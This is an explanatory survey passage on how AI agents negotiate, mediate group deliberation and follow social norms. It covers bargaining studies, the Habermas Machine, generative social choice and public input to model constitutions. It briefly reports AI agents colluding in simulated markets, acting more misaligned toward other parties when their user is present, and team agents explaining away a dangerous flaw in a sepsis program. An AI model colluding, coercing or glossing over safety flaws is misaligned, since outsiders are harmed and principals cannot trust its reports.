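People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices asked by people who gave that instruction.

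The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the market was friendlier than most. Still, the results undermine Nash's assumption that the parties have equal bargaining skill. If agents supply the skill, people can buy it, and those with weaker agents may not know how much worse their deals are.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with a theoretically rational negotiator in bargaining over supply contracts where the parties had private information. Two rational negotiators should agree within two rounds whenever there is something to gain from a deal. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. Accepting such a contract is a basic failure to serve the principal, because the agent could have avoided the loss by refusing.

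The outcome of a negotiation can depend more on the agent that holds a resource than on the agent that asks for it. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) studied 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something that another controlled, and every agent played both roles against every other. The holder accounted for 22% of the variation in results and the asker for 4%, even after the researchers removed the agents most likely to exaggerate the gap. How often a holder refused the first request also predicted how much it lost in total, even in other games. Bargaining theory would predict that the holder has a strong position, because it keeps the resource if the talks fail. When someone is choosing an agent to guard a budget, the agent's readiness to refuse requests may matter more than how well it argues.

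A loyal agent may also treat the other side worse. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), language models played both the agents and the users who guided them. With each of the three models that played the user, an agent earned more when its user was present, but misaligned behaviour became more common. Simulated users may be more demanding than real ones, but the result shows that serving a principal better (vertical coordination) can make dealings between principals worse (horizontal coordination).

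### Exclusion, collusion and coercion

A bargain that satisfies everyone involved can still harm people outside it. Dafoe and colleagues call this *exclusion* and give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with one another. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine a better-intentioned negotiation, in which agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company decide how to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. Each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. A deal could be Pareto-optimal for all four and still neglect the injured, who have no agent.

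*Collusion* is cooperation between parties who ought to compete, such as companies that keep prices high together. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even if the algorithms never communicate. *Coercion* means getting something from others through threats or force, and it draws on the same skills as cooperation. An agent that understands what others want also knows what they fear, and if it can make credible promises, it can make credible threats. Some cooperation depends on coercion, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the contract works because it punishes defectors. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments several parties must accept, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party can make alone.

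They still expect large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm, for three reasons. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. When everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, as when two evenly matched chess players both train, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. Large cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in both biological evolution and human history.

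In the example of the two households, the second argument holds only if the threats are evenly matched and the talks succeed. The first household raised its share from 5 hours to 7.5 by threatening to reduce the second's payoff by 2 units. If the second can threaten to reduce the first's payoff by 5 units in return, the disagreement point becomes (−5, −2) and the Nash solution goes back to 5 hours each. But if the talks fail and both households carry out their threats, they end up at (−5, −2) instead of (0, 0). Stastny and colleagues' agents failed to agree even when no one made threats, and Project Deal suggests that people may not get equally skilled agents. The second argument therefore depends heavily on the words "widely shared".

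Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto-optimal, such as a war or an overfished lake. They stress that aligning every agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. They expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

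One of their own experiments tested miscoordination. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while the original models failed in 2. The models are now very old and the test was small, but the agents failed because each had learned the correct convention for its own community.

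*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, argues that common standards can fix miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion follow from agents' incentives and will return whenever the rewards are high enough, whatever safety training the agents have had. This is true of an agent that cares only about its payoff, but training can also change what an agent cares about. Another 2026 paper with the same main title studies collusion between language models in simulated markets, and notes that any remedy faces the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Two sellers' agents agreeing on a price may behave much like two neighbours' agents agreeing on quiet hours.

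Groups can also fail without any conflict of interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. An agent working alone usually gave more weight to catching cases than a team of nine copies of the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. For two older models, the difference was 5 points or less. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the problem doesn't simply grow with capability.

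Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents that would have fixed a dangerous flaw when working alone kept to their assigned part, and either never tested the whole program or explained the problem away. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. They did best when they had a written statement of the safety requirements and one agent had the authority to change any part of the program. All these agents worked for the same principal, who could appoint that agent, but agents that represent different people would first have to bargain over who gets the authority.

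## AI mediators and representatives that help groups agree

Voting rules, welfare functions and bargaining solutions mostly take people's preferences and options as given. People who discuss a problem can change both. In the taxi example, somebody might suggest an office car park that stands empty at night. If the rider rates it 8 and the resident 6, both prefer it to the shopping streets (7 and 3) and to the depot across town (4 and 4), although neither has changed their mind. The resident might also mind a few parked cars less after hearing from a night-shift worker who depends on them.

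Human mediators look for such proposals but can only work with small groups. A language model can read hundreds of opinions and draft a proposal in seconds, so researchers have tried using one as a mediator.

### Writing a statement for a particular group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the UK for short written opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Their system then worked in four steps:

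1. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's written opinion.
3. A social welfare function combined these predictions into one score per candidate.
4. The group received the candidate with the highest score.

This reward model gives a separate score for each person, unlike the one in ordinary RLHF, so the designer can see and choose how the scores are combined.

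More than 70% of the time, people preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without the extra training. About half the questions divided the group that discussed them. On 41% of those questions, every member at least mildly agreed with at least one candidate statement.

To test whether the system used members' opinions or just wrote statements that were sensible whatever the group thought, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about as high. The lower agreement shows that the system was using the opinions. The effect is modest, perhaps because someone else in the group often held a similar view.

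Maximising the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted scores made no reliable difference to how people rated the results, although the same formulas gave very different answers about where to park the taxis. Sixteen drafts based on the same few opinions may be too alike for the choice of formula to matter.

A consensus statement can leave out what a participant wanted, as in an example the researchers picked at random from the divisive questions. Three people discussed speed limits. One wanted lower limits in built-up areas and better enforcement, another wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system produced a statement that current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement reflected the second person's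 reasons but did not include the call to lower the limits.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Much of the same team went on to build the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described in the journal *Science*. The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A group of about five people spends some 15 minutes on each question:

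1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the top candidates go to the group.
5. People rank these candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
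6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The model drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the group again ranks the best of them.

At the end, people choose between the winners of the two rounds. They never talk to one another directly, which mediators call *caucus mediation* because the mediator deals with each party in private.

The voting rule replaces the welfare function of the earlier system. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that rankings avoid the need to compare how strongly different people feel, and give people less to gain from exaggerating.

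They name the Schulze method as an example of a suitable rule. It measures the strength of a chain of majorities by the smallest majority in it, and ranks one option above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. Among the 23 people in the earlier voting example, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The direct link from A to B has a strength of 12, but the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 13, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, with chain strengths of 13 and 12, so B wins, whereas Borda's rule elected C.

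The method also has a property called *independence of clones*, which protects it from the trouble that near-duplicate answers cause Borda's rule.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system. The reward model also predicted preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had no special training for the task.

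### Results with human groups

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They gave these mediators some training and promised them a generous bonus for statements that the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Neither mediator's statements went through the critique stage. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The machine only narrowly beat amateurs, and Tessler and colleagues put more weight on its speed than on this result.

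Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it merely because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment some statements were revised without using the critiques. People preferred the revisions that used them.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group in the majority minus the share in the minority. A split of three against two scores 20 points, and four against one scores 60. Deliberation raised the score by about eight points on average, the equivalent of one person joining the majority in one out of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

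Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect by itself. Another 372 people rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups stayed as divided as before. But groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

A revised statement can take more account of the minority's objections and still help the majority win people over. The minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Yet in groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26%.

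Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on several characteristics. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The slant of the machine's statements did not predict which way people moved, which is some evidence that the machine did not steer them. These results do not show that people's views became better informed. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but this one did not. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes, in a sample description of the Habermas Machine, that the system does not inform participants.

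All these results come from one team at Google DeepMind, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments with people. Later researchers have mostly reused the team's data or tested language models alone. For instance, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) presents a method that builds a statement a few words at a time, keeping whichever partial text best suits the least satisfied person. It compares this method with the Habermas Machine on the original discussions, but a language model imitating the participants scores the statements.

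### Whether agreement is the right aim

Most critics accept the study's numbers but question the system's purpose. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around producing consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own positions through discussion. The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* objects that the study measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or understand one another.

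The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative uses of AI tend to ignore how politics involves organised factions competing for power. Waymo and its neighbours in Santa Monica might all endorse a statement that charging stations should be convenient and quiet, but agreeing on that statement would not resolve their conflicting interests, and the trucks, lights and cars would still be there. A mediator is more useful where people have misunderstood one another or overlooked an option like the empty car park.

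Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, because people may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that a designer could prompt the system to set out the disagreements instead. But a system that searches for the most widely endorsed text would reliably produce such an account only if people liked it best.

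### Bland statements and missing minorities

AI systems that write consensus statements are accused, like Borda's rule, of favouring bland compromises. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that went wrong, in which Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*) had AI agents speak for simulated people and draft a policy on swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest point at which they were allowed to stop. When the researchers replaced the written policy with a budget for the agents to divide among four priorities, the simulated people were harder to satisfy. Unlike a text, which can call all four priorities vital, a budget that gives more to one has to give less to another.

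Some of that easy agreement may come from the simulation. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of language models standing in for people agreed more than the people had. Real groups may therefore be harder to satisfy with vague wording, but tests on simulated groups will make a mediator look better than it is.

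In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that their machine wrote informative statements for groups of five but might produce short, bland ones for a thousand. They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for everyone. People could check the result at every level. But the layers could make things worse for some minorities. If 10% of residents share a view and are spread evenly, each is alone at their table. If every table's statement leaves out their view, it never reaches the next level.

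Summaries of many people's opinions seem to neglect minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest. These were general-purpose models without the Habermas Machine's voting stage. Still, a lone dissenter is easier to overlook in a crowd of 1,000 than in a group of five, where that person is 20% of the group and can write a critique that the model has to take into account.

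Even when a minority's view gets into the text, the rest of the group may dismiss it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior. When an AI rephrased the junior's private messages and posted them to the group, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. Groups were happier when the AI posted counterarguments of its own.

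### A short list that represents people in proportion

Instead of one statement for everybody, a system can publish several that contradict one another. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, build on a framework that Fish and colleagues had introduced. It treats the task as electing a committee, with statements as the candidates. Since the candidates include every statement that anyone could write, nobody can list them. The method instead asks a language model two kinds of question:

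- How highly would this person rate this statement, judging by what they have written?
- Which statement of at most this length would the largest number of people in this group rate at least this highly?

Suppose a method must represent 100 people with ten statements of equal length, so it assigns ten people to each statement. The list counts as proportional if no ten people have grounds for a joint complaint. Ten people have grounds if, for example, they would all rate some statement at least 4 out of 5, but each rates their assigned statement below 4. This proportionality condition is called *balanced justified representation*.

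"Balanced" refers to the equal numbers. If nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a list with one statement for each side gives everyone something they agree with, but makes the group look evenly divided. The balanced condition requires nine tenths of the text to express the majority's opinion. In the earlier example of a city split 50, 30 and 20% over taxis on residential streets, a ten-statement list would contain five, three and two statements for the three positions.

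The method builds the list from the top:

1. Ask the model for a statement that as many unassigned people as possible would rate 5.
2. Ask how each of those people would rate it.
3. If at least ten of them would rate it 5, add it to the list and assign it to the ten who like it most.
4. If not, lower the required rating to 4, and so on.

If the model answers correctly, no justified complaint can remain. Suppose ten people would all rate some statement at least 4, but each was assigned a statement they rated below 4. Until the method finished looking for ratings of 4, it assigned people only to statements they rated 4 or higher, so all ten must still have been unassigned at that point. But then a statement with at least ten supporters was still available, and the method would have added such a statement before moving on.

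Boehmer and colleagues proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If 100 people share a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. This version, which used GPT-4o, beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on an online discussion about improving a city, based on a language model's estimates of how satisfied the original writers would have been. An earlier pilot by Fish and colleagues, with hundreds of people, produced five statements meant to represent the US population's views on how far chatbots should adapt to each user.

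The guarantee covers only views that enough people hold. With ten statements, a view held by only 5% of people is not guaranteed one. The list also does not determine where the cars should wait, and neither does an ensemble of reward models.

### Public input to a model's rules

AI companies have used related methods to ask the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

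Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 20% of another scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a statement supported by 60% of each scores 0.36. The second statement scores higher even if the first group is four times as large, so that 76% of all participants support the first statement and 60% support the second. As with Nash welfare, multiplying protects a small group from being outvoted.

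It also filters out what the groups disagree about. Some participants wanted the model to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither principle entered the constitution, so the public gave no instruction on a question on which a chatbot may well have to take a position.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it more often recast the matter in positive terms where the other model refused. The public's principles therefore had a measurable but not dramatic effect. These tests measure success only indirectly, because they do not show whether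 participants prefer the model they helped to shape.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams in 2023 to design procedures for public participation. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, including that participation should lead to consensus. They recommend other forms of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry.

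In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings largely agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes to the document and left others out. The new wording affects a chatbot only as far as training makes it follow the document. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, so the public's role was only advisory.

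### Agents that deliberate for people

All these procedures take up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI has sped up the mediator's work without reducing the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its system gives each person an AI representative that writes and ranks candidate statements, and the person can edit or withdraw their opinions.

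Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested such representatives, which they call *pluralistic agents*, on people in November 2026. The 746 participants, recruited to resemble the US population, each took part in three processes in random order. In each process, the group had to divide a budget among four priorities in one area of AI safety. For AI and privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

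| Process | What the participant does | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Discusses the budget with four AI agents that play other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gives an interview to an agent, which then joins the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gives an interview to one AI model, which writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

Most people preferred taking part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The next table shows each process's advantage over the single model, in standard deviations.

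| Measure | Pluralistic agents | Direct discussion | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |

The difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. People generally agreed that their agent had represented them well, and their judgements of its accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction, so the gap apparently had some other cause. One participant complained of having had "no agency in the discussion", while another found it hard to keep up with the bots in direct discussion.

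People also changed their minds slightly more when they took part themselves than when agents discussed for them. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents' discussion. If deliberation is meant to make people reconsider their views, sending an agent makes it slightly less effective, though the difference is smaller than one might expect.

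No participant deliberated with another human, since even in "direct" discussion the other four members were AI agents playing invented people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare pluralistic agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not experienced. The study therefore shows that people find such a process acceptable, but it can't show whether five real people would accept a budget that their five agents had agreed on.

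### What gives an agent influence

A larger experiment, with 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, measured each person's influence as the similarity between their preferred budget and the final one. Similarity was 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets an equal split, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

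Agents had more influence when the person they represented told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later in the round and stating the preferred numbers also helped, and stating those numbers honestly worked better than exaggerating. Telling an agent to use logical arguments or personal stories made no difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 did better than those based on four other companies' models, and Mistral Large did worst. People with a better model may get more of what they want, as in Project Deal, where agents haggled over snowboards.

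The result on exaggeration is encouraging because it gives people a reason to report their preferences truthfully. The result on cooperativeness is not encouraging, because less cooperative agents got better results for the people they represented. In the study with humans, participants with such agents also liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. People therefore have a reason to choose stubborn agents, but if everyone did, the discussion would lose much of its value. Four out of five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns that it can use at any point, but have not tested this.

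### Power over the mediator

Whoever runs a mediator chooses the questions, the model, its instructions and the voting rule, and can influence the result through each. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), Oleart and Palomo Hernández fear that treating deliberation as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a particular idea of what deliberation should achieve is built into the Habermas Machine.

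Evidence suggests that small design choices matter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) shows that language models from several companies slant texts on many contested topics when they draft or improve them. It also examines a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain users' posts. Explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. In their simulations, such biases grew as they spread through a network. AI representatives may also drift towards the underlying model's own views. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions did so during a debate.

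A slant sways people more when they believe the source is neutral. Outside raters thought the Habermas Machine's statements were less likely than human-written ones to reflect the writer's personal opinion. In a letter summarised by MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that such trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices like the ranking method.

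Errors in these systems can unintentionally favour some people. The Habermas Machine predicts how each person would rank its drafts, and language models may be worse at this for people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues propose letting people see and correct these predictions. In the published experiments, people also ranked the final candidates themselves, so a wrong prediction could keep a good statement off the list but could not replace anyone's final vote. Holding such a vote becomes harder as groups grow, and the pluralistic agents study did not have one, since an AI wrote the final budget.

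Human mediators have biases too, but their biases vary. If one company's system mediates thousands of discussions with the same instructions, it brings the same bias to all of them. This uniformity also makes the bias easier to find, if outsiders can test the system. An auditor could submit the same opinions twice, with the majority and minority positions swapped, and compare the statements the system writes.

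## Aligning with a group's norms and institutions

Votes, bargains and mediators deal with questions that somebody has put to the group, but people settle most of their daily conflicts without them. For example, people in Santa Monica know that a visitor shouldn't honk under a bedroom window at 3 a.m., though they never voted on it, and they will object if he does. They share a *norm*, a rule of conduct that members of a group uphold by approving of or punishing each other's behavior. Some researchers think an AI system that serves a group should follow the group's norms, and the processes by which people make and change them, instead of combining the members' preferences.

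### What a contract leaves out

The argument starts from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every situation, listing even the foreseeable ones would take too long, and a court can't check everything that matters, such as how much care somebody took. People sign them anyway because they can rely on law and custom for the missing terms.

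In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that an AI system's reward function is an incomplete contract. Gillian Hadfield illustrates this with a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path after training, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid a dollar a box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she can imagine that if she broke one, her employer might dock her pay or fire her, and people who heard about it might not recommend her for other jobs. In effect, her reward is a dollar a box minus the penalties others would impose for behavior they object to.

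The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but that penalty would not cover the next obstacle, which may be a cat. If the designer later raises the reward per box and forgets to raise the penalty, breaking vases may again lead to a higher total reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can fill the gaps in its instructions from the law and culture around it, as the worker does.

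This is also appealing for a system that affects many people, because the missing terms often protect people who aren't parties to the contract. Waymo's instructions to its fleet presumably deal with riders, batteries and waiting times. In Santa Monica, nuisance law added a term protecting the neighbours' sleep, but only after their sleep had been disturbed. A planning system that could predict the judge's view would have had a reason to put the chargers elsewhere, without anyone having to decide whether the neighbours were principals or how much weight their utilities deserved.

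The worker spares the vase partly because she wants to keep her job. A robot has no job to lose, so its ability to predict blame does not affect its behavior unless its training gives blame some weight, and the designer has to choose how much.

### Classifying and enforcing

In Hadfield's account of human *normativity*, members of a group classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable and enforce that classification, even against people who have not harmed them personally. She claims that no other primate does this.

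The classification can differ from the result of adding up preferences. Suppose nine households on a street dislike the colour of the tenth household's front door. A majority vote would have it repainted, and so would an unweighted sum of utilities if the nine cared enough. But all ten households may agree that people choose the colour of their own door, and they would side with the owner against a neighbour who tried to repaint it. A system that used only colour preferences would miss this agreement and misjudge the case.

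On Hadfield's account, mutual expectations sustain such a rule. People punish what they think others would punish, partly because others may punish them if they don't. A council of elders or a supreme court has authority because everyone expects everyone else to follow its decisions. Hadfield calls these *institutions*, a term she also applies to informal practices, such as colleagues discussing whether it was all right to leave the milk out in the office kitchen. Institutions have to keep the rules stable enough for people to plan their lives, but also revise them when newcomers arrive or circumstances change. She thinks groups whose institutions managed both did better than the rest.

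Hadfield has a different objection to each of the two usual ways of telling an AI system what people want. Her objection to RLHF is that the preferences it relies on go out of date. Norms about wearing masks shifted repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a model trained on one month's judgements could have been wrong by the next. An audience member suggested that each person has a mental picture of the group's norms, which RLHF could extract. Hadfield agreed that people have such a picture, but replied that they keep updating it, so a model trained on it would still need to detect changes.

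Hadfield argues that written constitutions are of little use without institutions to interpret them. Drafters choose vague phrases such as "due process" so that the text can outlast their circumstances. The phrase guides people because courts apply it, under rules about who may speak, what counts as evidence and how nine judges who disagree reach a decision. A developer who trains a model on a list of principles supplies a text but no institution to interpret it. Hadfield mentions image generators that learned not to draw only white men and then applied this rule to German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would have known not to do this, or would have asked whether the picture was for a history professor or for someone like Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* cast actors of colour as the American founders.

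An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. Developers can do something about the first fault. Anthropic tried with its public constitution experiment, and *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method for deriving principles from wide public input. The second is harder to correct because the model interprets its constitution afresh in every conversation and the user has nowhere to appeal.

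Hadfield wants to create some of the missing institutions. Juries of ordinary people could judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable, and a system could query an online service during a task to find out how people would classify its next action. But her approach also needs something like a constitution. Before a system joins a workplace, it must be told to follow the norms it finds there, how far to follow them, and what to do if they conflict with the law, because it can't learn these instructions from the workplace.

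### Why pointless rules can help

Many norms have no obvious use, such as rules about what to wear on one's head. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, calls these *silly rules* and argues that they carry information. Thefts may be rare, so a newcomer has few chances to see whether the group punishes thieves. But if people scold a bare-headed visitor every day, the newcomer learns that the group enforces its rules.

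Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a second benefit. They used reinforcement learning to train populations of 12 agents, eight of which at a time gathered berries in a simulated world for 1,000 steps. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps after an agent eats one. Every further berry is then worth 1 point to that agent instead of 4. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly learn which one poisoned it.

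Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. The experiment had three conditions:

- *No rules*: no berry is taboo.
- *Important rule*: the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats it changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see this itself.
- *Silly rule*: the poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry.

Punishing an agent that has changed colour earns a reward, as the table shows.

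| Action | Points for the agent that acts | Points for the other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry while healthy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Punishes an agent that broke no taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Punishes an agent that broke a taboo | 15 | −35 | −20 |

Even a well-aimed punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, so a taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning. The agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, because punishment followed soon after they ate the berry, but they never learned to avoid it without rules. After the initial learning, groups with either set of rules earned more in total than groups without rules.

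For part of the training, the groups with the silly rule earned the most, even though they spent effort punishing members for eating something harmless. Köster and colleagues compared the two sets of rules in ten successive periods. The silly-rule groups were ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and their lead in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

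The order in which the agents learned explains this result. They first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing, then got better at catching those that had broken a taboo. They learned to avoid the forbidden berries only after punishment had become quick and reliable. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. This practice carries over from one rule to another because chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offender ate, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

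Two further checks support this account. First, the researchers placed agents alone in an empty room with a single object, and those trained with the silly rule were better at avoiding the poison and quicker to punish an offender. Second, among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 that also had the silly rule, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance.

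An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), states two limits. The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing it also reduces reward. The researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the norms did not emerge from the agents' behaviour. These agents also started with no knowledge of punishment, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about it and may need less practice.

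The experiment is encouraging for AI alignment, but it also reveals a difficulty. The agents punished violations of the useless taboo in the same way as violations of the useful one, so a newcomer watching them could learn what was forbidden but not which rules kept the group healthy.

### Whether language models can learn a group's norms

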